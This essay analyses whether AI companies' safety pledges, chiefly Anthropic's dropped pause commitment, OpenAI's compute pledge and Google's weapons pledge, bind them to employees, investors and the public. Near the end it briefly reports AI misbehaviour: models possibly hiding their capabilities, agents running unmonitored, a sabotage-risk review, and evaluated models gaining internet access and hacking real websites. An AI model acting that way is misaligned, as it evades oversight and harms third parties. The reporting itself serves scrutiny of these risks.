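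The comparison with oaths fits some pledges better than others. Oaths are solemn, and people who swear them rarely keep the right to amend them, as a company does when its board can revise its pledge. The Accord, which chief executives signed beside a president who compared it to a constitution, is more like an oath than the RSP is. Treating a pledge as an oath could also make it harder to escape than a promise. Ana can ask Ben to release her from a promise, but someone bound by an oath with no counterparty has nobody to ask. Companies that write revision clauses are evidently trying to avoid such an obligation.

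**The duty not to impose grave risk.** Perhaps the public doesn't need a promise. People already have a claim that others not expose them to serious danger without good reason, just as Ella has a claim not to be left beside a busy road. Anyone a dangerous model puts at risk could complain, including people who have never heard of AI, and no government could waive the complaint for them. The pledge would still matter as evidence. If a company once wrote that training more powerful models without certain safeguards was too dangerous, it should be able to explain what has changed.

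This is the best account of what companies owe to most people, but it does not replace the others. Anthropic's argument that stopping alone could leave the world less safe directly answers a complaint about risk, and if it is true, the company may have wronged nobody by continuing. But if Anthropic had promised someone a pause, the argument would at most excuse breaking that promise.

The duty also gives the parliamentarians little basis for a complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the model was dangerous, because a late report does not by itself hurt anyone. They complained that Google had promised to be open about its testing and then released the model before outsiders could see the results. That complaint depends on the pledge. The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit and announced the commitments, had a clearer right to make it than the parliamentarians did.

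## Pledges to employees and investors

The British government could complain about Google's late report because it had dealt directly with the company. Employees and investors also deal directly with an AI company, which knows who they are and receives their work or money. A recruit who asks about a safety pledge and then takes the job has heard and accepted the pledge. If the company later wants to be released from the pledge, it can ask her.

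This doesn't make every employee a promisee. An engineer who joined for the salary and never thought about the pledge is more like Carl, who overheard Ana promise Ben a lift. The same goes for an investor who would have bought the shares without the pledge.

### Pledges in recruitment

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the company's commitments as firmer than they proved to be, and of using them to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Drake Thomas partly conceded this. He thought talk of staying behind the frontier had mattered considerably more to recruits, but that the RSP had certainly played some role. He regretted any part he had played, though he remembered being fairly open about his view that a unilateral pause was unlikely.

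Thomas supports the new policy, so his concession is good evidence that the RSP attracted some staff. It doesn't show how many, or what they were told. A candidate who talked to Thomas may have concluded that Anthropic would probably never pause. Another may have talked to one of the colleagues who told Oliver Habryka that the policy bound the company to the mast. Only the second candidate has much of a claim under Principle F, but both may have one under the authority account.

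Companies could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the pledge in the offer letter, where employers already set out salaries and notice periods. An AI company that mentions its safety policy in interviews could use the letter to state what happens if it weakens the policy. For example, staff could be allowed to leave within six months and keep shares they would otherwise lose. This would cost the company little if it meant to keep the pledge.

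### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. In the same announcement, it invited researchers to apply.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

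Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends partly on how the promised share is calculated. Suppose it had secured 100 machines by July 2023. The pledge could mean that 20 of them would work on the problem for all four years. It could also mean a total of 20 machine-years over the period, which averages five machines at a time. On the second reading, a team that never had close to 20 machines might still have received its share. On either reading, the promised amount would become a smaller fraction of OpenAI's total as it bought more machines, because the pledge covered only what it had secured by the date of the announcement.

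OpenAI chose the figure and published it alongside a call for applicants, many of whom would have assumed the generous reading, so due care required it to explain which reading it meant. It could also argue that it made the pledge to a research problem, not to a particular team, and that it has until July 2027 to supply the rest. This is a poor answer to the researchers who joined in 2023, because they needed the machines while they worked there and would gain nothing from machines supplied after they had left.

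Unlike Anthropic's pause commitment, the computing pledge didn't depend on dangerous capabilities that might never be developed. The researchers could see within months whether they were getting the computing power they had counted on. Outsiders couldn't see this, and learned of the shortfall mainly from people who knew the team.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees had demanded a pledge before they accepted one. In 2018, thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. The signatories asked for a clear policy that Google would never build warfare technology. That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The principles were plainly a response to the employees, but gave them less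 than they had asked for, since Google said it would continue other work with the military.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Business Insider reported that employees wrote many critical posts on Google's internal message board, where one asked, "Are we the baddies?" Parul Koul, a Google engineer and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that she found it deeply concerning that Google had dropped the commitment without input from its employees or the public.

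Koul's complaint is about release, and it is hard to say what release would have required. If each person who signed the letter was a promisee, Google would have needed the agreement of thousands of people, many of whom had left the company. It makes more sense to treat the workforce as a single promisee, so that a majority could release the company. But on List and Pettit's view, a group can decide this only if it has a procedure for doing so, and most of Google's staff had none. A recognised union could provide one. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to unionise, partly because Google had removed the pledge.

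Hassabis himself may once have been a promisee. According to TIME, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the laboratory's leaders that it would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. If so, they had a strong claim, because they sold their company partly in return for that promise. Hassabis could give up his own claim in 2025, but he had no obvious authority to give up the claims of engineers who had joined DeepMind because of the promise.

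### People who helped write the pledge

Hassabis's position is common at AI companies, where the staff who care most about a safety policy often help write it. Habryka doubts that the senior Anthropic employees who reassured him could say they were deceived. He points out that they drafted the RSP and almost certainly took part in the decision to change it.

He may be right about deception, but someone can help make a promise for a company and also be one of the people it is made to. A director who lends money to her own company can insist on repayment even though she signed the loan agreement for both sides. Helping to draft a pledge mainly affects how much a person can claim to have expected from it. Someone who wrote the revision clause knows how easily the board could use it, so she can't reasonably have counted on the pledge as much as a recruit who only heard about it in an interview.

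Taking part in the withdrawal matters more. An employee who argued for dropping the pledge has released the company from its obligation to her. If she argued against the change, lost, and then did the editing because it was her job, she hasn't released the company, because carrying out a decision isn't consenting to it. Thomas's case is less clear. He felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version when he read the drafts of version 3.0. But he endorses the change, so he probably has no complaint about it, and his regret is more about what others had reason to believe.

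Employees' financial gains complicate these claims. Habryka says the employees concerned are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, which could leave some of them with nothing to recover under the reliance account. Nadia, the engineer who gave up $180,000 in salary because of a pledge, has lost nothing financially if her shares have since risen by a million dollars. But she didn't accept the shares in exchange for releasing the company from the pledge. If they rose partly because the company never had to stop, she has also made money from something she joined it to prevent. She might use the money for the same cause. Anthropic matches some donations, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $2.0 billion in charges for the matching programme in a single quarter. Such donations could make up for some of what she wanted, but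 only she can decide whether they do.

If former employees could lose shares by criticising a company, their silence also doesn't show that they have forgiven a broken pledge. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms.

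### Investors who wanted the pledge and investors who pay for it

Some investors want a company to be cautious, while others see a pledge to stop work only as a threat to their returns. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible, but couldn't confirm, that Anthropic had also used its commitments to raise money from investors who cared about safety. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, but asked whether Ó hÉigeartaigh was thinking of the Series A, the company's first large round.

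Investors in Anthropic's $124 million round in May 2021 can't have relied on the RSP, which didn't exist until more than two years later. The next round, of $580 million in April 2022, also preceded the policy. Investors in those rounds might have relied on what they heard about Anthropic staying behind the frontier, as Dustin Moskovitz's impression suggests, but that is a separate complaint with different evidence.

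Later investors could have read the RSP before they invested. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* tracks Anthropic's valuation while the RSP commitment stood. It rose from $4 billion to $183 billion by September 2025, and had reached $380 billion when Anthropic removed the commitment. Most of the money therefore came from these later investors. This doesn't show that they invested because of the RSP, and the growth in Anthropic's sales is a simpler explanation for most of them.

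Large investors could also have asked for more than a published policy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the company's planned flotation, preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors. Their rights agreement with the company is not public. An investor with that much influence who cared about a pause could have tried to get that commitment written into the agreement. If he didn't, he probably wasn't relying on it heavily. A small investor had no such chance, so his failure to ask is weaker evidence of how much he relied on it.

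Anyone who bought shares between September 2023 and February 2026 bought part of a company that had publicly committed to pause in certain circumstances. Even investors who never wanted the pledge would have had no more grounds to object to a pause than someone who buys a field with a public footpath across it has to object to walkers.

### What Anthropic's filings tell investors

People who buy shares when Anthropic goes public will do so on different terms. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are about risks. They include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Huxiu's Chinese summary, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书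 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), notes that Anthropic says it will use the RSP and the Frontier Safety Roadmap to address such risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also lists its own views on safety as a risk, because they might provoke "political backlash".

A promise gives the listener grounds for complaint if something goes wrong, whereas a risk warning removes them. A shareholder who has read that Anthropic manages risk through the RSP can look up the RSP and find that it is voluntary and that the board may amend it. She can't claim that Anthropic promised her it would pause, and because the policy has said since April 2026 that it may, she can't claim that it promised never to pause either.

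The general tone of a filing can still create expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but that slowing down has to involve the whole industry. Investors who understood the filing that way had some reason to be surprised when, a few weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else.

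Investors get better notice than other people. Rijo reports that on 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing to add that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Securities law requires companies to keep a prospectus accurate while they are selling shares, so buyers received this warning before the company declared it had met the threshold. Job candidates had no similar right to advance notice of version 3.0.

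Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of the law, but a prospectus is addressed to people who might buy shares, and a company doesn't break any pledge to other people by leaving them out of it.

The law also protects investors mainly against misleading statements, not against changes of plan. Even false reassurance may be too vague to support a claim. Shareholders sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as its claim that clients' interests always came first. In 2023 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a group because it was not persuaded that such general statements had affected the share price. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes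 that the motto was not legally binding. "We commit to pause" is much more specific than either statement. An investor who bought shares because of that pledge would have a better case if she could show that the company had already decided to drop it.

### When investors and other promisees conflict

A company that has pledged to pause may find that pausing would cost its investors a great deal. Shareholders are entitled only to what remains after the company has met its obligations, so the directors' duty to them doesn't settle whether to keep the pledge, although directors sometimes speak as if it does. A board can't refuse to repay a bank just because shareholders would prefer a dividend. Likewise, if a safety pledge was a promise, shareholders are entitled only to the profits the company can make while keeping it.

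This reply works only if the pledge was a promise. If it was a statement of intention, the promisee has no claim to weigh against the shareholders' interests, and directors of an ordinary company may have to put those interests first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk unfit to run a public forum, but their duties required them to sell because his 2022 offer was far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

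Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety without failing in their duty, so a public benefit corporation can't easily claim that the law forced it to abandon a pledge.

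The public gains no new right from this status. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Experts told Ortutay that the arrangements Anthropic describes give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Balancing is also weaker than promising, because directors can consider safety afresh in every decision and find each time that profit matters more, while a promise is supposed to settle some of those decisions in advance.

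Anthropic's shareholders will have little formal power to press for such a decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The company warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If they do, the discount compensates them in advance for the risk that the company will put safety first.

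Anthropic employees other than the founders will get a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. That would give Anthropic's staff the kind of collective procedure that Google's staff lacked, though a right to overrule the trustees is very different from a right to approve changes to the RSP.

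The pressure to keep going may come more from suppliers than from shareholders. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It needs revenue from future models to pay for them, so a pause lasting years could force it to default. Suppliers would have a real claim, but the company created that claim itself. If Ana promises Ben a lift and then agrees to start work at the same hour, she owes something to both Ben and her employer, and the new job doesn't release her from her promise to Ben. A company that pledges to pause should therefore make sure it can afford to, for instance by negotiating the right to resell computing power it doesn't use.

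### Donors

Investors can hope for a profit, but a donor who gives money for a purpose gets only the pursuit of that purpose. Elon Musk gave about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

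The verdict was about the timing of the lawsuit and left open whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. OpenAI's other defence is more relevant to that question: Musk had supported creating a for-profit company in 2017, as long as he controlled it. If he did, he can't object that OpenAI was never supposed to seek profits. But that wouldn't mean he had agreed to a for-profit company under someone else's control, and he couldn't release OpenAI from what it owed to its other donors.

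## What is owed when there is good reason to abandon a pledge

Anthropic gave a serious reason for dropping its pause commitment, which was that the world might become less safe if it stopped alone. Even if that argument is right, the company may still have owed something to the people it made the commitment to. What it owed them, if anything, depends on which reasons a promise is supposed to withstand, and on what obligations remain when a reason is strong enough to override the promise.

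### Reasons that a promise excludes

Once Ana has promised Ben a lift, she can't weigh her wish to sleep in against his wish to catch his flight as if she hadn't promised. Joseph Raz explained this with *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Riedener and Schwind describe his view in *The Point of Promises*: an obligation combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that rules out some of the considerations against it. Ana's promise rules out tiredness and more attractive plans for Friday morning. It doesn't rule out her daughter's illness, which may still outweigh her reason to drive Ben.

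Scanlon's Principle F makes a similar allowance, since it requires a person to do what he promised unless he has a "special justification". The principle doesn't list these justifications, but they can't include every ordinary inconvenience, or a promise would add very little obligation.

The commercial cost of a pause is clearly an excluded reason. Any pause would cost an AI company money, and people who read "we commit to pause" would have assumed that Anthropic had accepted this. The claim that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely is different, because the commitment was meant to prevent catastrophes. Similarly, a bodyguard who has promised never to leave his client's side should leave if his presence is drawing gunfire toward the client.

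But this argument is very convenient for a company that makes money by carrying on. People make promises partly because they expect to reason badly when the time comes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they are likely to rationalise when they are rushing to release a model.

### Whether competition was a change of circumstances

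A reason for breaking a promise is usually weaker if the promisor knew about it when he made the promise. Hobbes applied this idea to agreements in which each side has to trust the other. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that fear of the other side defaulting can void such an agreement only if the fear comes from something that happened after the agreement was made. His reason was that a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from keeping the promise.

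The idea applies more widely. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it in December, when he hopes to get a bonus. If the bonus doesn't come, he still has to repay the loan on time, but if a flood destroys his house, the lender should probably give him longer.

Competition was plainly foreseeable in 2023. When METR introduced the idea of RSPs that year, it discussed what would happen if cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead, and it suggested a clause to deal with this. Anthropic put a narrower clause in its own policy. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. It had hoped governments would see the dangers by then and help.

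That hope was reasonable. Karnofsky points out that RSPs appeared a few months after the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first warned publicly of catastrophic risks, and shortly before the Bletchley Park summit and an American executive order on AI. Someone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected much stronger regulation by 2026. But Anthropic knew that governments might not act, and it didn't make its commitment conditional on their acting. The failure of regulation is therefore closer to the missing bonus than to the flood. Karnofsky also says that this failure was already well known by February 2026 and did not prompt the revision.

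Anthropic's experience with testing is a better candidate for a real change. It had expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of this uncertainty. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

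This makes a pause less useful as a warning to others, who may not believe there is anything to worry about, but no less useful as a precaution. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not it could convince anyone else of the danger.

### Karnofsky's case for the revision

Karnofsky's argument depends only partly on changed circumstances, since he thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He mainly argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would not reduce risk. Some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. With the evidence so uncertain, Anthropic would look deluded, and people might take its next warning less seriously. He also thinks a company is more persuasive if it is winning when it calls for a general slowdown. He doesn't rule out unilateral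 pauses entirely, and has written a private document on when one would be justified, but he doubts that anyone could specify those situations in advance.

He also argues that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable, but they were becoming harder to make. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

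He also thinks unreachable targets, such as protection against state-backed hackers, misdirected effort. Even the achievable ASL-3 security standard drew staff towards a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and perhaps away from many duller improvements. He compares pursuing an unreachable target to a runner trying to beat the world record, who will probably run slower than if he tried to beat his own.

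Finally, Karnofsky worries that people who treat every loosening of a pledge as dishonourable will make companies afraid to admit mistakes. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard.

Together these points make a strong case for a different policy, but it is less clear that they all justify breaking a promise. Suppose a man has promised his wife that he will stop driving if his eyesight fails, but keeps putting off his eye test. The promise has distorted his judgement, but withdrawing it would do little to make the roads safer. He should let her book the test. Anthropic could similarly have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, although Karnofsky says qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest were hard to find.

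Later events give his prediction about honesty some support. In November 2026, when crossing the threshold for dramatically faster AI research no longer meant an automatic pause, Anthropic declared that it had done so, although it could have pointed to its current models and waited. But this is a single case, and Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where it also had legal reasons to be candid.

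Anthropic could have addressed the misdirected effort by replacing poor security measures with better ones, while keeping the pledge to pause. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks staff can't work towards both an achievable plan and a standard that would keep risk very low. But that argument is mainly about how to set staff priorities, so most of the case for breaking the promise rests on his claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would do no good.

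### What the critics accept

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it in unfavourable conditions, not just when it is easy to make. He is right about what makes a commitment valuable, since a company that will pause only when pausing is easy and popular hardly needs to promise anything. But this doesn't show that a commitment must hold however bad conditions become. If Ana has promised to drive Ben to the airport, she should do it in heavy rain, but not through a flood.

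Habryka, who accuses Anthropic of breaking its word but thinks it was right to drop the policy, concedes more to the company. He would like it to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the RSP. If it stopped for that reason, he says, it would look as if it had trapped itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Another commentator observed that critics of the revision talked about duties while its defenders talked about consequences, and Habryka replied that both were right.

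thezvi likewise accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody could afford to write strict rules if they were permanent. But thezvi thinks the bar should be much higher than it is, and that companies should be willing to bear some real costs even when they have come to think a rule is foolish.

These views conflict with Karnofsky's less than they seem to. Ana does the right thing if she stays home with her sick daughter, but she still owes Ben a phone call. Similarly, Karnofsky can be right that Anthropic should have dropped the commitment, and Habryka can be right that the company is accountable for dropping it. Karnofsky is wrong only if judging a revision on its merits means treating it as though Anthropic had never promised anything.

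### What a justified breach leaves owed

Philosophers also call residual duties, such as Ana's duty to call, *secondary obligations*. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that they serve the reasons for the original obligation as far as is still possible. Riedener and Schwind give the example of Norah, who has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday. Someone else takes the book on a trip and doesn't bring it back until Sunday. Norah isn't at fault, but she should give Oscar the book on Sunday because he still wants it.

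Riedener and Schwind develop this into a general account. They think every valid promise has a *point*, a reason to do the promised act for the promisee's sake, and that this point determines what a promisor still owes after breaking the promise. The promisor communicates the point, often without stating it. Nathan, who promised his children that he would give up smoking and then smoked at a party, owes them an apology and must also quit again, because his health still matters. Melody promised her partner fidelity and ruined the relationship with a long affair. She owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate, because there is no relationship left to protect.

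The point of a promise also determines whether a substitute is good enough. If Eve has promised to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd, she may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, as long as she tells him in time. But if Alice has promised to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week, she can't send him Led Zeppelin records instead, even if they would cheer him up. Her company and the records are such different goods that Brandon could reasonably prefer either, so he gets to choose.

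One implication of this account favours Anthropic. If a promise loses its point, the obligation disappears too. Leo promised Karen a model ship for her collection, but he needn't give it to her if she has sold the collection and wants the ship for firewood. If the point of the pause commitment was to reduce catastrophic risk, and pausing alone would no longer reduce it, perhaps Anthropic did not owe anyone a pause.

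But Riedener and Schwind don't leave this judgement to the promisor. They imagine Rose, who promises to help with the baptism of Sam's daughter, then loses her faith and comes to think the ceremony is pointless. She still owes Sam her help if he could hear all her arguments and reasonably go on believing that baptism is good for his child. People who wanted Anthropic to pause could likewise hear Karnofsky's predictions about rivals and reasonably disagree with them, especially as he thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances. His argument alone therefore doesn't cancel the obligation.

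Even if a pause really would have been wrong, Anthropic would still have owed something. In an extreme example, Uma promises to help Theo get a job by killing another applicant. She must not kill anyone, but Riedener and Schwind think Theo can still ask her to proofread his application, because helping him find work was a legitimate aim. By the same reasoning, a company that must not pause because pausing would increase the danger should do whatever else it can to reduce that danger.

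### The February 2026 revision

A company that justifiably drops a safety pledge may therefore owe a warning, an explanation, an apology, amends to those who lost by relying on the pledge, and the closest achievable substitute for what it promised. Anthropic met some of these duties better than others. It changed its pledge before any pause was due, but gave the public no advance notice of the new text. Its explanation was unusually full, describing which of its original hopes had failed, and Karnofsky answered a long list of likely objections.

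Anthropic has mostly not apologized for revising its commitments. It said the revision "amplifies what worked" in the old policy, and Karnofsky said he was excited about the new one. He and Drake Thomas each acknowledged that the company had made its old commitments sound too firm, but they wrote as individuals, and an apology has to come from whoever made the promise.

This complaint was also made in 2024, when Anthropic loosened the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* wished that the company had presented the weaker rules more as an apology, or had promised to fix them later. In 2026, Anthropic could have apologised for promising too much in 2023, or for letting people believe the promise, without conceding that the revision was a mistake.

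In its announcement, Anthropic also offered nothing to people who had acted on the pledge. It could have paid compensation to any employee who had turned down a higher salary, and it could have started to make amends to its public defenders by frankly admitting that its critics had been right to doubt the commitment.

Anthropic did more to provide the nearest achievable thing to what it had promised. It kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI emphasised, and added the roadmap, the Risk Reports and some external review. None of these fulfils the original promise. Someone who was promised a pause could reasonably refuse to accept a report instead, because they would only learn about a dangerous model from a report, whereas a pause would protect them from it.

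The case for the reports is stronger if they are treated as second-best performance. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its contribution to risk with its rivals' contributions, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. According to Karnofsky, the company would also have to describe what it had done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This preserves part of METR's original advice that a company carrying on under such conditions should say openly that its scaling was no longer safe. But GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. If only collective action can solve the problem, a company that has given up acting alone should be working very hard to bring it about.

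### How the substitutes have worked

Outside review has improved the Risk Reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the first report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied on evidence that had emerged since the model's release and found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had used a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to update the public version. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, with access to the unredacted text.

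The August report persuaded thezvi, who had doubted that the reports would be worth much, that Anthropic was disclosing a good deal, some of it alarming, that it could have kept to itself. The company revealed that it was using an unreleased model internally that was somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run unmonitored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how its assessment could be wrong, for example because models might be better at hiding their capabilities than the company believes.

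Disclosure is a limited replacement for a pause. Anthropic argued in the report that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. thezvi replied that the company had failed to notice when models in one of its evaluations gained unintended access to the internet and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. It found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. Readers can learn about such failures from a report, but nobody outside the company can use it to make Anthropic stop.

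External review also remains largely optional. The policy requires it only for highly capable models whose reports Anthropic has significantly redacted. Since April the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but it did not request one for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation.

The roadmap is the easiest substitute to check, because Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes and keeps the original wording of old goals in its archive, *Previous goals*. The main results by 19 October were:

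| Goal | Target date (2026 unless stated) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April | Anthropic started two |
| Report on policies for keeping customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without much work on physical security |
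| Outdo outside bug-hunters at getting around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |

This is a respectable record for eight months. To meet the goal about bug-hunters, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the best human attempts in 24 tests. The system won 23 and tied one, taking a day or two each time instead of weeks or months.

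The weakest case is the goal about Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after its target date. It had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed, which is a good reason to drop a check. But it also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic disclosed this shortfall itself, as it had committed to do, though a company still bound to pause if its safeguards fell behind would have had more at stake.

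Some outsiders still want Anthropic to restore its original pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made reversing changes introduced in version 3.0 its first recommendation to the company. It praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits, but judged that companies' frameworks in general had "weak teeth".

In November, Anthropic delayed the training and release of new models, which came closer to fulfilling the purpose of the old commitment than any report could. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The delays show that Anthropic could slow down alone without having promised to. They are also some evidence against the claim that acting alone is pointless, although a delay of weeks sets a company back far less than the pause of several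 years that Karnofsky had feared.

### Promises that were wrong to make

Habryka objects mainly to the promise itself, since he thinks Anthropic should never have published the old RSP. Karnofsky comes close to agreeing. He would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would react to later changes. He also recalls thinking, while he was promoting RSPs, that it would be impossible to protect models from state-backed hackers if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported such targets anyway, because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do, and thought they could start work and eventually "figure something out".

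Suppose a builder promises a family that their house will be ready in June, although he knows he would need unusual luck to finish by then. In May he is behind, and he decides to finish late rather than skimp on the wiring. He is right to break his promise, but he wronged the family by making it. He can't excuse himself as Ana can when her daughter falls ill, because he created the conflict by promising too much. He should apologise for the promise as well as the delay, and he has a stronger duty to pay for the family's temporary flat.

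If Anthropic was in the builder's position, the best argument for its revision increases what it owes, because the clearer it is that a unilateral pause was always a bad idea, the harder it is to justify having committed to one. Anthropic could answer that the commitment was a reasonable gamble in 2023, when governments seemed ready to act, and that it led to better safeguards and to similar policies at other companies. But it would then have to justify the revision by changed circumstances, and most of the problems it cites were foreseeable.

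Blaming companies for promising too much may lead them to promise less, as Karnofsky fears, and that would be a loss if it discouraged pledges they could keep. But Anthropic had an option between an ambitious promise and silence. It could have written prominently in 2023 that it would pause only if its main rivals did the same. This would have impressed fewer people, but it would have left Anthropic with much less to explain in 2026.
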